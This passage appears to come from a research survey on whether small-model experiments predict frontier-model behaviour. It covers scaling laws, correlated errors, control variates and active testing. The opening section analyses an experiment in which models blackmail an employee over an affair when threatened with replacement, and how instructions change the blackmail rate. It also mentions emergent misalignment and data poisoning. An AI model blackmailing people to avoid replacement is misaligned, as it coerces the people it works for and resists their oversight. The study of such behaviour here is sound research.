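For Gemma, a is 15, b is 28 and n is 100. The logarithm of 15/28 is −0.624, with a standard error of 0.287, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.31 to 0.94. The instruction reduced Gemma's blackmail by an estimated 46%, but the interval is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 6% to 69%.

For Ministral, the reduction is 56%, with an interval from about 3% to 80%. For Llama 3.1 70B, which went from three cases to one, the interval runs from a 96% reduction to a threefold increase. The Llama counts are too small to show whether the change had an effect, and one or two mistakes by GPT-4o, the judge, could have produced the difference.

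Together, the three models give better evidence that the instruction reduces blackmail. If the relative reduction is the same in all of them, the combined estimate is 51%, with an interval from 23% to 68%. That range includes Anthropic's 61%, but also reductions less than half as large. Even if the frontier figure were exact, the share of blackmail that remains with the instruction could be twice as large in the small models as in the frontier model.

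The claim also depends on measuring the effect as a relative reduction. The instruction lowered the blackmail rate by 59 percentage points in the frontier model, 13 in Gemma and 10 in Ministral. It divided the odds of blackmail by about 41 in the frontier model, 2.2 in Gemma and 2.5 in Ministral. By either measure, the instruction had a far larger effect in the frontier model. The post gives no reason for preferring relative reductions, and none of the three measures is obviously the right one.

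The claim "regardless of model scale" is based on only three of the seven models. Three of the others never blackmailed by default in 100 runs, so they could not show a reduction. Each of these three could still have a true rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of never blackmailing in 100 runs. One reader of the post made the same point in a comment.

A less extreme measure can reveal an effect even when the rate of blackmail is zero. The experimenters searched each model's written reasoning for words about using the affair as leverage. With the permissive instruction, the share of Phi-4's responses containing such words rose from 23% to 56%, though only one response in 100 was blackmail. Keyword searches are crude, as the post acknowledges, but this one revealed an effect, much as the probability of the right answer revealed differences between training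 sets when accuracy did not.

### One scenario and one hosting service

The 100 runs of each condition repeat a single item, so they measure chance variation between runs but not how much the model's behaviour would differ in other scenarios.

The post's results show that changing the scenario can greatly change the blackmail rate. In the standard version, the model has a goal that conflicts with the company's new direction and is also threatened with replacement. Gemma's blackmail rate fell from 28% to 0% when the experimenters removed the threat, and to 1% when they kept the threat but removed the conflict. The intervals for the safety instruction don't account for these changes or for differences between blackmail and other kinds of harm. The post lists its reliance on one scenario as a limitation and proposes testing sabotage-like cases, such as corporate espionage, next.

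The experiment cost about $18 in total, mostly for GPT-4o's judgments, according to the post, so more runs would be cheap. Ten times as many would cost about $180 and narrow Gemma's interval to about 36% to 55% if the observed rates stayed the same. For generalizing beyond this scenario, it would be better to spend the money on many different scenarios with a few runs of each.

Although several of these models are small enough to run on a laptop, the experimenters ran them through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to various hosts. Because hosts differ in the ways described earlier, a researcher who downloads Ministral may not see the same 18%. If different hosts handled the default and safety runs, that could also account for part of the difference between the two results. Repeating both conditions with the same downloaded file would rule this out.

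The permissive instruction had much larger effects. It raised Ministral's blackmail rate by 50 percentage points (95% interval 38 to 62) and Gemma's by 33 (20 to 46). But Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about Ministral's size, stayed at 0% while still writing coherent responses, so either model would have been a poor guide to the other. Llama 3 8B also stayed at 0%, but its responses became incoherent, so its result can't be used to judge its willingness to blackmail.

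The post describes the small models' rates of 61% and 68% as comparable to those of frontier models, but the small models had permission and the frontier models did not. The experimenters plan to try the permissive instruction on frontier models, which would show whether it affects them the same way.

### The case for matched small models

Ministral and Qwen come from different companies, which trained them differently. Upadhyay and colleagues want to remove such differences with the matched "analog" models described earlier. They propose that developers release each analog one to three months after the original. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

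The blackmail results support this reasoning. With the permissive instruction, models of nearly the same size differed by up to 68 points, so a small model that shares the target's training should be a better stand-in than an arbitrary small model. Outsiders could also test such a model when a developer keeps its largest model closed.

Shared training does not guarantee that results transfer between sizes, though. The two Qwen models in Kurtulush's study came from the same developer and generation, yet step-by-step prompts had opposite effects on their programming scores. Distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's outputs, might even introduce a difference. Bowen and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason the small Gemma 2 models were more vulnerable to poisoning than the large ones.

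Upadhyay and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons to expect transfer. The first is that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, so an intervention on a small model has a counterpart in a large one. This reason is more relevant to steering vectors than to prompts. The second is that capabilities improve smoothly with size, which they take to mean that interventions also have predictable effects. But an effect is the difference between the scores with and without the intervention, and that difference can change sign even when both scores improve smoothly with size.

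Upadhyay and colleagues also cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, but describe it inaccurately. They say that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its performance on MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA after fine-tuning on the outputs of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The study's small models came from the GPT-4 family, not GPT-2, though the smallest were only at about GPT-2's level. Its tests covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and predicting which of two replies people prefer, and did not include MMLU, APPS or TruthfulQA.

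Burns and colleagues measured the share of a performance gap that the large model recovered:

(score after training on the small model's labels − small model's score) / (score after training on correct labels − small model's score).

On the language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap after ordinary fine-tuning on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that reinforces the large model's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On the task of predicting people's preferences, ordinary fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10%.

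The same result is a lower percentage when measured as a share of the gap than as a share of total performance, which may account for part of the discrepancy. If the small model scored 60% and the large one could reach 90%, recovering 80% of the gap would give 84%, or 93% of the large model's best score. But this would not explain the wrong model and benchmarks, and using the share of total performance would hide the poor result on preferences.

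The study also covers the separate question of whether a large model can learn from a weaker model's labels without copying its mistakes. The large model did so partly because it differed from the weaker one. Larger models agreed with the weaker model's errors less often, even though their training rewarded agreement.

Still, one part of the study supports developing methods on small models. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and kept the full GPT-4 for the final tests, where the extra training term worked very well. The same term did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small, so a developer who tested it only on small students would have rejected it. Burns and colleagues could see the method's promise because they tested it on a range of sizes, which a single analog would not provide.

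Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage. They recommend continuing to check against the large models. This position is more cautious than their claim that safety methods reliably transfer, and it fits the evidence better.

### The case against relying on weak models

Some people who work on AI safety expect research on today's model organisms to contribute almost nothing to controlling much more capable systems. They think its findings won't hold even for moderately stronger or different models. They also object that this research focuses on deliberate deception, which they consider a small part of the danger.

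The reversals across sizes give this view some support. Insecure code had no consistent effect on most of the models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, but it had a large effect on the biggest. If current models differ this much from each other, they may differ even more from future systems that are better at planning and acting.

But the prediction that findings from small models will fail in larger ones is too broad for current models. Emergent misalignment appeared both in models with half a billion parameters and in GPT-4o, and larger models were more susceptible to poisoning in most of the families that Bowen and colleagues tested.

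A more moderate view is that individual results will not carry over, but that experiments on more capable future models might reveal general rules about how training shapes a model's values. Such rules could help researchers reason about systems they cannot yet test. Even people who find this plausible worry that the subject may be as hard to study as human psychology.

Much of this disagreement concerns systems that nobody has built, so experiments on today's models can't settle it. The claim behind the proposal for analog models is easier to test. A developer with a frontier model and a matched small one could apply the same prompts and fine-tuning data to each and publish how often the effects agreed.

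## What the records of released models show

Public leaderboards list scores for hundreds of released models, and some also store each model's answer to every question. Anyone can use these records to compare small and large models without running either. But a leaderboard normally tests all its models under one condition, so most of these records don't show how changing the conditions affects a model's results.

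### Curves fitted to weaker models

Developers can extrapolate a scaling law within one model family, but most families come in only three to five sizes, and families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto pooled many families by measuring ability directly from benchmark scores.

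One study collected the scores of 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. It used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of the benchmarks that reproduce most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first accounted for nearly 80% and was roughly an average across the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

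If S stands for a model's values on these three scales, C for its training compute and p for its accuracy on some other task, the method assumes that

S ≈ θ log C + ν

log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ β·S + α.

The constants θ and ν differ between families, but β and α are the same for all of them. Two families may need very different amounts of compute to reach the same ability, but the method predicts that they will score the same on the new task once they reach it. The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between.

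Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. They tried this on four tasks on which earlier work had reported sudden jumps in ability, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. Their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. On the arithmetic tasks, so many of the 47 models were nearly perfect even with so little compute that the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter to make prediction harder.

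Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions remained accurate. This is better evidence than a test on models they already had, although it covers only four months of releases.

To predict a large model's score, the method needs that model's own scores on the standard benchmarks as well as results from small models. The benchmark scores place the large model on the curve, and they are often public even when the model's size is secret.

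The same approach can predict an effect by fitting one curve for each condition. In an invented example, a model has ability s on a single scale, and its log-odds of a right answer are s − 3 with a direct prompt and 1.5s − 3 with a step-by-step prompt.

| Ability s | Direct | Step by step | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 18.2% | +6.3 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 50.0% | +23.1 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 95.3% | +22.2 |
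| 6 | 95.3% | 99.8% | +4.5 |

The gain at abilities 1 and 2 doesn't reliably predict the gain at 6, but someone who knew both curves could predict it exactly. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves for GSM8K with and without chain-of-thought prompts, and in both cases the curves from weaker models predicted stronger models' scores fairly well. Of the evidence from released models, this comes closest to what the researcher with two prompts needs. She could run both prompts on a dozen small models and use the frontier model's published scores to place it on the two curves. Ruan and colleagues list suitable sets of eight and twelve models with at most 7 billion parameters, though she would need newer models and harder benchmarks today.

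The effects of chain-of-thought prompts on GSM8K are easy to predict because they are very large. If the curves for scores with and without the prompt are each off by 4 points, and their errors are independent, the predicted gain will typically be off by 5.7 points. That would be accurate enough to predict a gain of 40 points, but not a gain of 2.

Predictions also get worse as the gap in training compute between the small models and the target grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models in the Pythia family to predict the results of its 12-billion-parameter model from training compute. The forecasts were useful only when they included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Results on individual tasks can be even harder to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance improves steadily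 with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others. Across 66 tasks, predictions from S-shaped curves were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points, compared with 1.99 for a neural network trained on the records of earlier models.

### Full scores from a few questions

A second line of work, called benchmark prediction, estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions. The method learns from "source" models that have answered every question, then estimates the score of a target model that has answered only some. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, claimed that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a score on MMLU, which has about 14,000.

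Many of these results come from randomly splitting a collection of models into sources and targets. *SimBA* (2025) did this with 80% of its models as sources and predicted the performance of the rest with almost no error, in two cases using only a single dataset. A random split leaves nearly every target with both weaker and stronger source models, so the method only has to interpolate.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and no more than 50 questions per target model. When the models were split at random, most methods worked well. One of the best chose 50 questions at random and used regression to predict the full score from the answers. Its average error was 37% lower than when the plain score on 50 random questions was used as the estimate.

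When they then used the weaker models as sources and the strongest as targets, most of the methods no longer beat the plain average of 50 random answers. In an example with image classifiers, the regression trained only on models below 80% accuracy gave much worse estimates for models above that level. Errors were also larger for targets whose answers were less like those of the source models. Only one method still did consistently better, and its gains were modest. It used its predictions only to correct the plain average for an unusually easy or hard sample of questions, an idea discussed in the next section.

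This is consistent with the success of the observational scaling laws, because the standard of comparison is different. For a model with 80% accuracy, the plain average of 50 answers is off by about 4.5 points on average, so a forecast that is off by 5 points fails Zhang and colleagues' test. The same forecast might be respectable for a task the target has never attempted.

People usually use a small model to learn about a stronger one, so the target lies beyond the range of the surrogates. Nearly all the methods performed poorly in this situation, even with 50 of the target's own answers, which a researcher who has run only small models would not have.

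### Whether models fail on the same questions

If small and large models missed the same questions, a researcher could find a frontier model's weak points by testing a small one on a laptop. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to measure this overlap, compared BERT models of five sizes. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model did worse than the next largest on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But repeating the last stage of training with a new random seed changed about 8% of a model's answers, so the comparison could not separate the effect of size from chance.

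Zhong and colleagues therefore trained 50 versions of each size and recorded how often each size got each item right. As a control, they formed two groups that each contained equal numbers of large and small models, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. On 4.2% of items, the largest size was right at least 40 percentage points less often than the smallest. In the control, gaps that large appeared on only about 0.35% of items. The largest models were thus truly worse on at least about 4% of the items, although their overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Some of these items had wrong labels, but others were labeled correctly.

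*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models also make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models that were from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they were otherwise unrelated. Two frontier models may therefore share more mistakes with each other than either shares with a small model.

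The best recent measurements for small models come from Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). They asked each of 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 estimation questions, about 350 times per question. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times the true value has an error of +1.

Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The two correlations would be about equal if all the models had the same average error on any given question, so the models differ in which questions they get wrong and by how much.

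Averaging each model's answers to a question removes most of the randomness. The averages correlated at 0.827 between models, but a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure. Methods that limit the influence of these questions gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.67. All the models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and removing this common trend left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. At a correlation of 0.65, one model's errors account for about 42% of the variation in another's. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data.

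A correlation between models also depends on how one calculates it. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined five versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B with different fine-tuning. The versions' results correlated at 0.90 across all the questions in MMLU and GSM8K, but their average scores on the two benchmarks correlated at only 0.46. The second figure measures how closely two versions' averages would rise and fall together across new sets of questions.

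The average gives each benchmark equal weight. GSM8K has less than a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so its score varies much more by chance and accounts for 91% of the variation in the average. The versions' results correlated at 0.94 on MMLU questions but only 0.40 on GSM8K questions. A high overall correlation can therefore hide low agreement on one benchmark, even between closely related models. When Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation of the averages rose to 0.92.

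Models may agree more on the kinds of mistakes they make than on individual questions. *CritICL* (2026) ranked types of failure by how common they were in weak and strong models of the same family. When it pooled several weak models, their ranking correlated with that of the strong models at 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama, a closer match than any single weak model achieved. Small models may therefore help a researcher decide which kinds of failure to look for in a large one.

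### Shared difficulty

Two models can have highly correlated results without reasoning alike. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and each model has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 10% chance on a hard one. Suppose also that, among questions of equal difficulty, one model's success is independent of the other's. Both models would then be right on 41% of all questions, compared with 25% if their results were unrelated, and their results would have a correlation of 0.64.

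Attractive wrong options have a similar effect on shared mistakes. If 75% of each model's wrong answers go to the most tempting of three wrong options and the rest are split evenly between the other two, two models that choose independently will agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, which is almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found.

Faulty answer keys can add to the agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six of 46 GPQA questions that all four of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose D and the key listed B. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of their questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors only slightly. They do not claim to know why the errors correlate, since either similar training text or the way the questions were written could produce the same pattern.

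When two models agree because the same questions are easy or hard for both, their agreement also doesn't predict whether a prompt will affect them in the same way. In the earlier example, two models agreed on most questions but responded to the prompts in opposite ways.

### Family, date and size

Among released models, size varies together with family, training data and release date. Suppose a step-by-step prompt adds 10 points to the scores of two models from a 2023 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The same prompt adds only 2 points for two models from a 2026 family, with 70 and 400 billion. A line fitted to all four would show the gain shrinking with size, although size makes no difference within either family. A small model from 2026 might also gain only 2 points.

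König and colleagues treat release date as a prominent confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Newer families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. This may be due to better designs or to training data that increasingly resembles the benchmarks, and the records alone cannot separate the two. The same problem affects observational scaling laws, because the scores of a model trained on benchmark-like questions may overstate its ability on other tasks.

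*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before comparing them. This reduces the advantage of models already trained for the task. But as König and colleagues say of a similar method, it measures how well a model adapts to a task rather than how capable it was before.

Even the family labels can be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, but the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. Developers also choose which models to release. Yang and Chen cite a case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public platform and released the best, which makes the published score higher than a typical variant's.

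Even perfect records of scores under one condition would not show how changing that condition affects the scores. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared two small models on 2,365 school science questions. Qwen2 1.5B scored 3.8 points lower than Llama 3.2 3B with no solved examples in the prompt, but 16.6 points higher with two. The effect of adding the examples differed by 20.4 points between the models, which nobody could have predicted from the first set of scores. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons. Most involved the same Llama model, whose score on this test dropped when the examples were added but not when they were presented as earlier turns in a chat.

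Records of how several models responded to the same change are more useful, but they are rare. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks forecasters to predict whether fine-tuning on a given dataset will make a model misbehave. In one test, the forecasters also saw what had happened when strictly weaker models were fine-tuned on the same data. Across 426 cases, this information made every frontier forecaster better at predicting which models would become misaligned. Some of the improvement may come from learning which datasets are harmful to models in general, so the test does not measure how often a weak model's result holds for a stronger one.

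## Using a small model to make tests of the large one cheaper

A researcher who can afford to run the frontier model on only 500 of 12,000 questions can run a small model on all 12,000 and combine the results to get a more precise estimate of the frontier model's score. If the small model is a poor surrogate, she gains little or no precision, but the estimate is still right on average because it is based on the frontier model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues found that only one benchmark-prediction method still worked for the strongest models, and it was of this kind.

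### Correcting a sample with control variates

The simplest such design uses control variates, an old technique from simulation. For a benchmark of 12,000 questions, it goes as follows:

1. The researcher runs the small model on all 12,000 questions, and it gets 60% right.
2. She draws 500 of the questions at random and runs the large model on them. It gets 75% right.
3. She looks up the small model's score on the same 500. It is 63%, or 3 points above its score on the whole benchmark, so her sample is probably a little too easy.
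4. She lowers the large model's score to allow for this.

The size of the correction depends on how closely the two models' results move together. If S and L are the small and large models' results on an item, the corrected score is

mean of L on the sample − β × (mean of S on the sample − mean of S on all items),

where β is the covariance of L and S divided by the variance of S. She estimates β from the 500 questions that both models answered. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, β is 0.44 here, and the corrected score is 75 − 0.44 × 3, or 73.7%.

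Averaged over many random samples, the small model's score on the sample equals its score on all the questions. The correction therefore averages zero for any fixed β, even if the small model's answers are useless. Estimating β from the same 500 questions adds a slight bias, but this bias shrinks much faster than the standard error as the sample grows.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use this method to combine real-world tests of cars and robots with cheap simulator runs. With n items run on both platforms and k items run only on the cheap one, the best β multiplies the variance of the plain average by

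1 − ρ² × k/(n + k),

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. In the example, n is 500, k is 11,500 and ρ is 0.5, so the factor is 0.76. The variance is 24% lower, which is what she would get from running the large model on about 658 questions. Alternatively, she could run it on about 380 questions and match the precision of 500 without the correction.

### How the saving depends on the correlation

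The factor contains the square of ρ, so a weak correlation saves very little. The table keeps n at 500 and k at 11,500.

| Correlation ρ | Reduction in variance | Equivalent number of target items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 505 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 547 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 658 |
| 0.7 | 47% | 943 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 2,235 |

Running the small model on more questions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the variance falls by at most 9%.

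Savings in practice have been modest. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined human ratings of summaries and answers with automatic scores, and cut the cost by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same scores has a lower worst-case variance, so a better formula would not have helped. One automatic score ranked systems much as people did, but its correlation with human ratings of single answers from one system was only 0.31. A surrogate that ranks models or prompts correctly may likewise save little, because the saving depends on agreement on single items.

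Human raters also disagree with each other, and no automatic score can predict the resulting variation in ratings. The same problem arises when the target model samples its answers at random. The small model may predict how hard a question is for the target, but not whether the target will answer it correctly on a given attempt.

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, compared pairs of chatbots using human judgments, with another language model's preferences as a control variate. This reduced the number of human judgments needed by up to 12.2%, or by up to 24.8% after they fine-tuned the evaluating model on existing judgments of other chatbots. The evaluating models gave badly biased results when used alone, but still made the human results more precise. The share of judgments saved is about ρ², so someone planning a test can estimate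 it from a small pilot before deciding whether the extra work is worthwhile.

A large difference in ability limits the correlation between the two models' results. If the small model gets 60% of the questions right and the large one gets 95%, the correlation can't exceed 0.28, even when the large model is right on every question that the small one gets right. The variance then falls by less than 8%. The correlation may be higher if the small model's right-or-wrong result is replaced with the probability that it gives the right answer. Luo and colleagues raised the correlation by training a function to predict the expensive measurement from the cheap one and from features of each test case. They could not then use the paired training cases for the estimate.

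For the researcher's two prompts, L and S are each model's differences in score between the prompts on each item. Taking differences removes most of the shared difficulty that makes models agree, so the differences are likely to be much less correlated than the scores. If their correlation is 0.2, her 500 questions give about as much precision as 520 would without the small model. A negative correlation of the same size would help just as much, because β would also be negative.

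### Letting the small model choose the items

With control variates, the researcher still chooses the target's questions at random. In active testing, the researcher uses the small model to select more of the questions the target is likely to get wrong, then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

Suppose a small model is unsure of its answers to 1,000 of 10,000 questions and confident about the other 9,000. The researcher runs the target on 50 questions from each group, and it gets 20 of the uncertain ones and 1 of the confident ones wrong. The raw error rate of 21% is far too high, because half her sample came from a tenth of the questions. Weighting each group by its size gives

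0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%.

The standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 for 100 questions drawn at random.

With a bad surrogate, this design can be worse than random sampling. Each error in the confident group adds 1.8 points to the estimate, whereas each error in a random sample of 100 adds only 1. If the small model's confidence were unrelated to the target's errors, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be 3.0 points, higher than if she had sampled at random.

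Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested a version that draws items one at a time. If there are N items in all and the evaluator can afford M of them, the mth item drawn gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q was its chance of being drawn at that step. When all the remaining items have the same chance, the weight is 1. An item that had a higher chance gets a lower weight, and an item that had a lower chance gets a higher one.

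The study mainly concerns cases where questions are plentiful but correct answers are expensive because people have to supply them. The small model is given a few labelled examples and then estimates how badly the target will probably do on each remaining text. Across four text-classification datasets, several versions of the target, and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median error was 32% lower than with random sampling. Because the study measures squared error, random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to match this. The 32% figure combines results for surrogates with 7 and 70 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked well when the target had 70 billion.

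The method failed in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a 70-billion-parameter target on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the target's loss was highest, 75% were mislabeled. A strong surrogate is confident about such a review, so the review is unlikely to be selected but gets a high weight if it is. The wrong label then produces a huge loss, which the weight multiplies. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate had worked well on the same data without this step.

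An evaluator who runs active testing once also needs to know how far off the result might be. Berrada and colleagues estimated the mean squared error of the active-testing estimator by resampling the weighted losses. Their approximate 95% intervals, which are for this error and not for the model's score, contained the true value 88% of the time. The figure was about 94% for most runs with at least 100 labels.

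The researcher's problem is slightly different, since she has an answer key and wants to run the target model fewer times. For this case, Berrada and colleagues favoured items on which the small model had done badly. This beat random sampling on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

Most of the models in these experiments were versions of Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and the tasks needed only a one-word answer. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to newer models that write out their answers, including some from the Qwen 3.5 and GPT-5.4 series. The adapted method did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the small model is confident about a question that is hard for the target.

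Their alternative is closer to the example with two groups. The small model answers each question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the small model's answers vary in meaning. The evaluator draws questions at random within each group, taking a somewhat larger share from groups where the small model is less consistent. The rule for dividing the budget includes a large constant, so no group's sampling rate can be much more than 1.67 times another's, which keeps the weights moderate. On average, this saved 22.9% of the labels, about as much as control variates would save with a correlation of 0.48.

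An evaluator can also combine the two techniques by choosing items actively and then correcting the result with a control variate. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that this gave better estimates than earlier methods, but they tested it on tabular and image data, not on language models.

### The limit for judges

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers ask another model to judge whether each answer is right, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. A small local model would be a very cheap judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

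The proof assumes that the true score and the judge's verdict each take one of two values, right or wrong, that people label a random sample of the answers, and that the estimate is unbiased and ignores the content of the questions. Under these conditions, n labels combined with the judge's verdicts can be worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues then assume that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels.

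A high rate of agreement with people is not enough to show that a judge will save labels. Suppose a frontier model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdict is correct for 900 of the 1,000. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.44, and each human label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. If it catches only 50 of the wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and each label is as useful as 1.25. A judge that approves every answer is also correct 900 times, but it saves no labels.

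In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the gain was usually below a factor of two and often much smaller. It exceeded two when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was somewhat larger when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, though only for one standard estimator.

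The limit of one half doesn't always apply. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, and then a weak judge may be more accurate than the model it judges. The proof also doesn't cover choosing which answers people label instead of drawing them at random, although a stratified version of this rarely gained more than a factor of two in the paper's tests of the strongest models. The limit also need not apply when there is an answer key and the small model answers the same questions instead of judging. If the small model gets 70% of the questions right, and the target gets all of those right plus another 5% of the questions, ρ² is 0.78.

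*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects an LLM judge's verdicts for the judge's error rates. It finds that the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone only for some combinations of those rates and the evaluated model's true score. Otherwise, an evaluator would do better to use only the human labels. Control variates largely avoid this problem, because β is close to zero when the verdicts are uninformative.

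### Screening many options in two stages

So far, the small model has helped to estimate one score or one difference. Researchers more often want to choose among many options, and testing all of them on the target is expensive. Suppose the researcher's colleague has a current prompt for the frontier model and 40 possible replacements. They could proceed as follows:

1. Run all 41 prompts on the small model and keep the best four replacements as finalists.
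2. Run the current prompt and the four finalists on the target, with 3,000 questions each.
3. Draw 12 of the 36 rejected prompts at random, and run each on the target with 500 of the same questions.

Assuming the 14% discordance rate used earlier, the 3,000 questions are enough to detect a 2-point difference, or to show equivalence within ±2 points if there is no difference. With 500 questions, the test of the rejected prompts would usually detect a gain of about 5 points, so it can only reveal large mistakes. In total, the target model answers 21,000 questions, instead of the 123,000 needed to run all 41 prompts on the full 3,000.

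The rejected prompts are included in the target run to reveal false nulls, which are changes that show no gain on the small model but would help the target. If the colleague ran only the finalists on the target, every prompt tested there would have done well on the small model, so no false null could appear. The screening could look successful because the finalists gained 3 points each, even if a rejected prompt would have gained 8.

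The 12 have to be a random sample of the 36, rather than the prompts that just missed the cut, so that each represents three prompts. If two of the 12 help, the best estimate is that the small model wrongly rejected about six. If none shows a gain, the colleague can be about 95% confident that fewer than nine of the 36 would gain 5 points, allowing for the one-in-five chance that the test misses such a gain. Up to eight could still be false nulls, so a clean result from 12 prompts is only moderate evidence that the screening worked. Testing more of the rejected prompts would strengthen that evidence.

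They should write down the margin, the numbers of questions and prompts, and the rule for choosing finalists before they run anything. Otherwise, they could widen the margin until a finalist passes, or stop testing rejected prompts as soon as a few have failed. They also need to decide what to do if a rejected prompt does well. With 12 tests, one prompt may appear to help by chance, so it makes sense to run it again on new questions and, if it helps again, test the other 24 rejected prompts.

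*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses a similar approach to planning but selects items rather than options. A language model rates every item, and people rate a subset. A formula gives in advance how many ratings of each kind to collect, based on how well the model's ratings predict the human ones.

The 16 replacements tested on both models also add to the record of past changes that an evaluator needs to calibrate a surrogate. A record of finalists alone would cover a narrow range of effects on the small model and would omit changes that showed no measurable effect on it.
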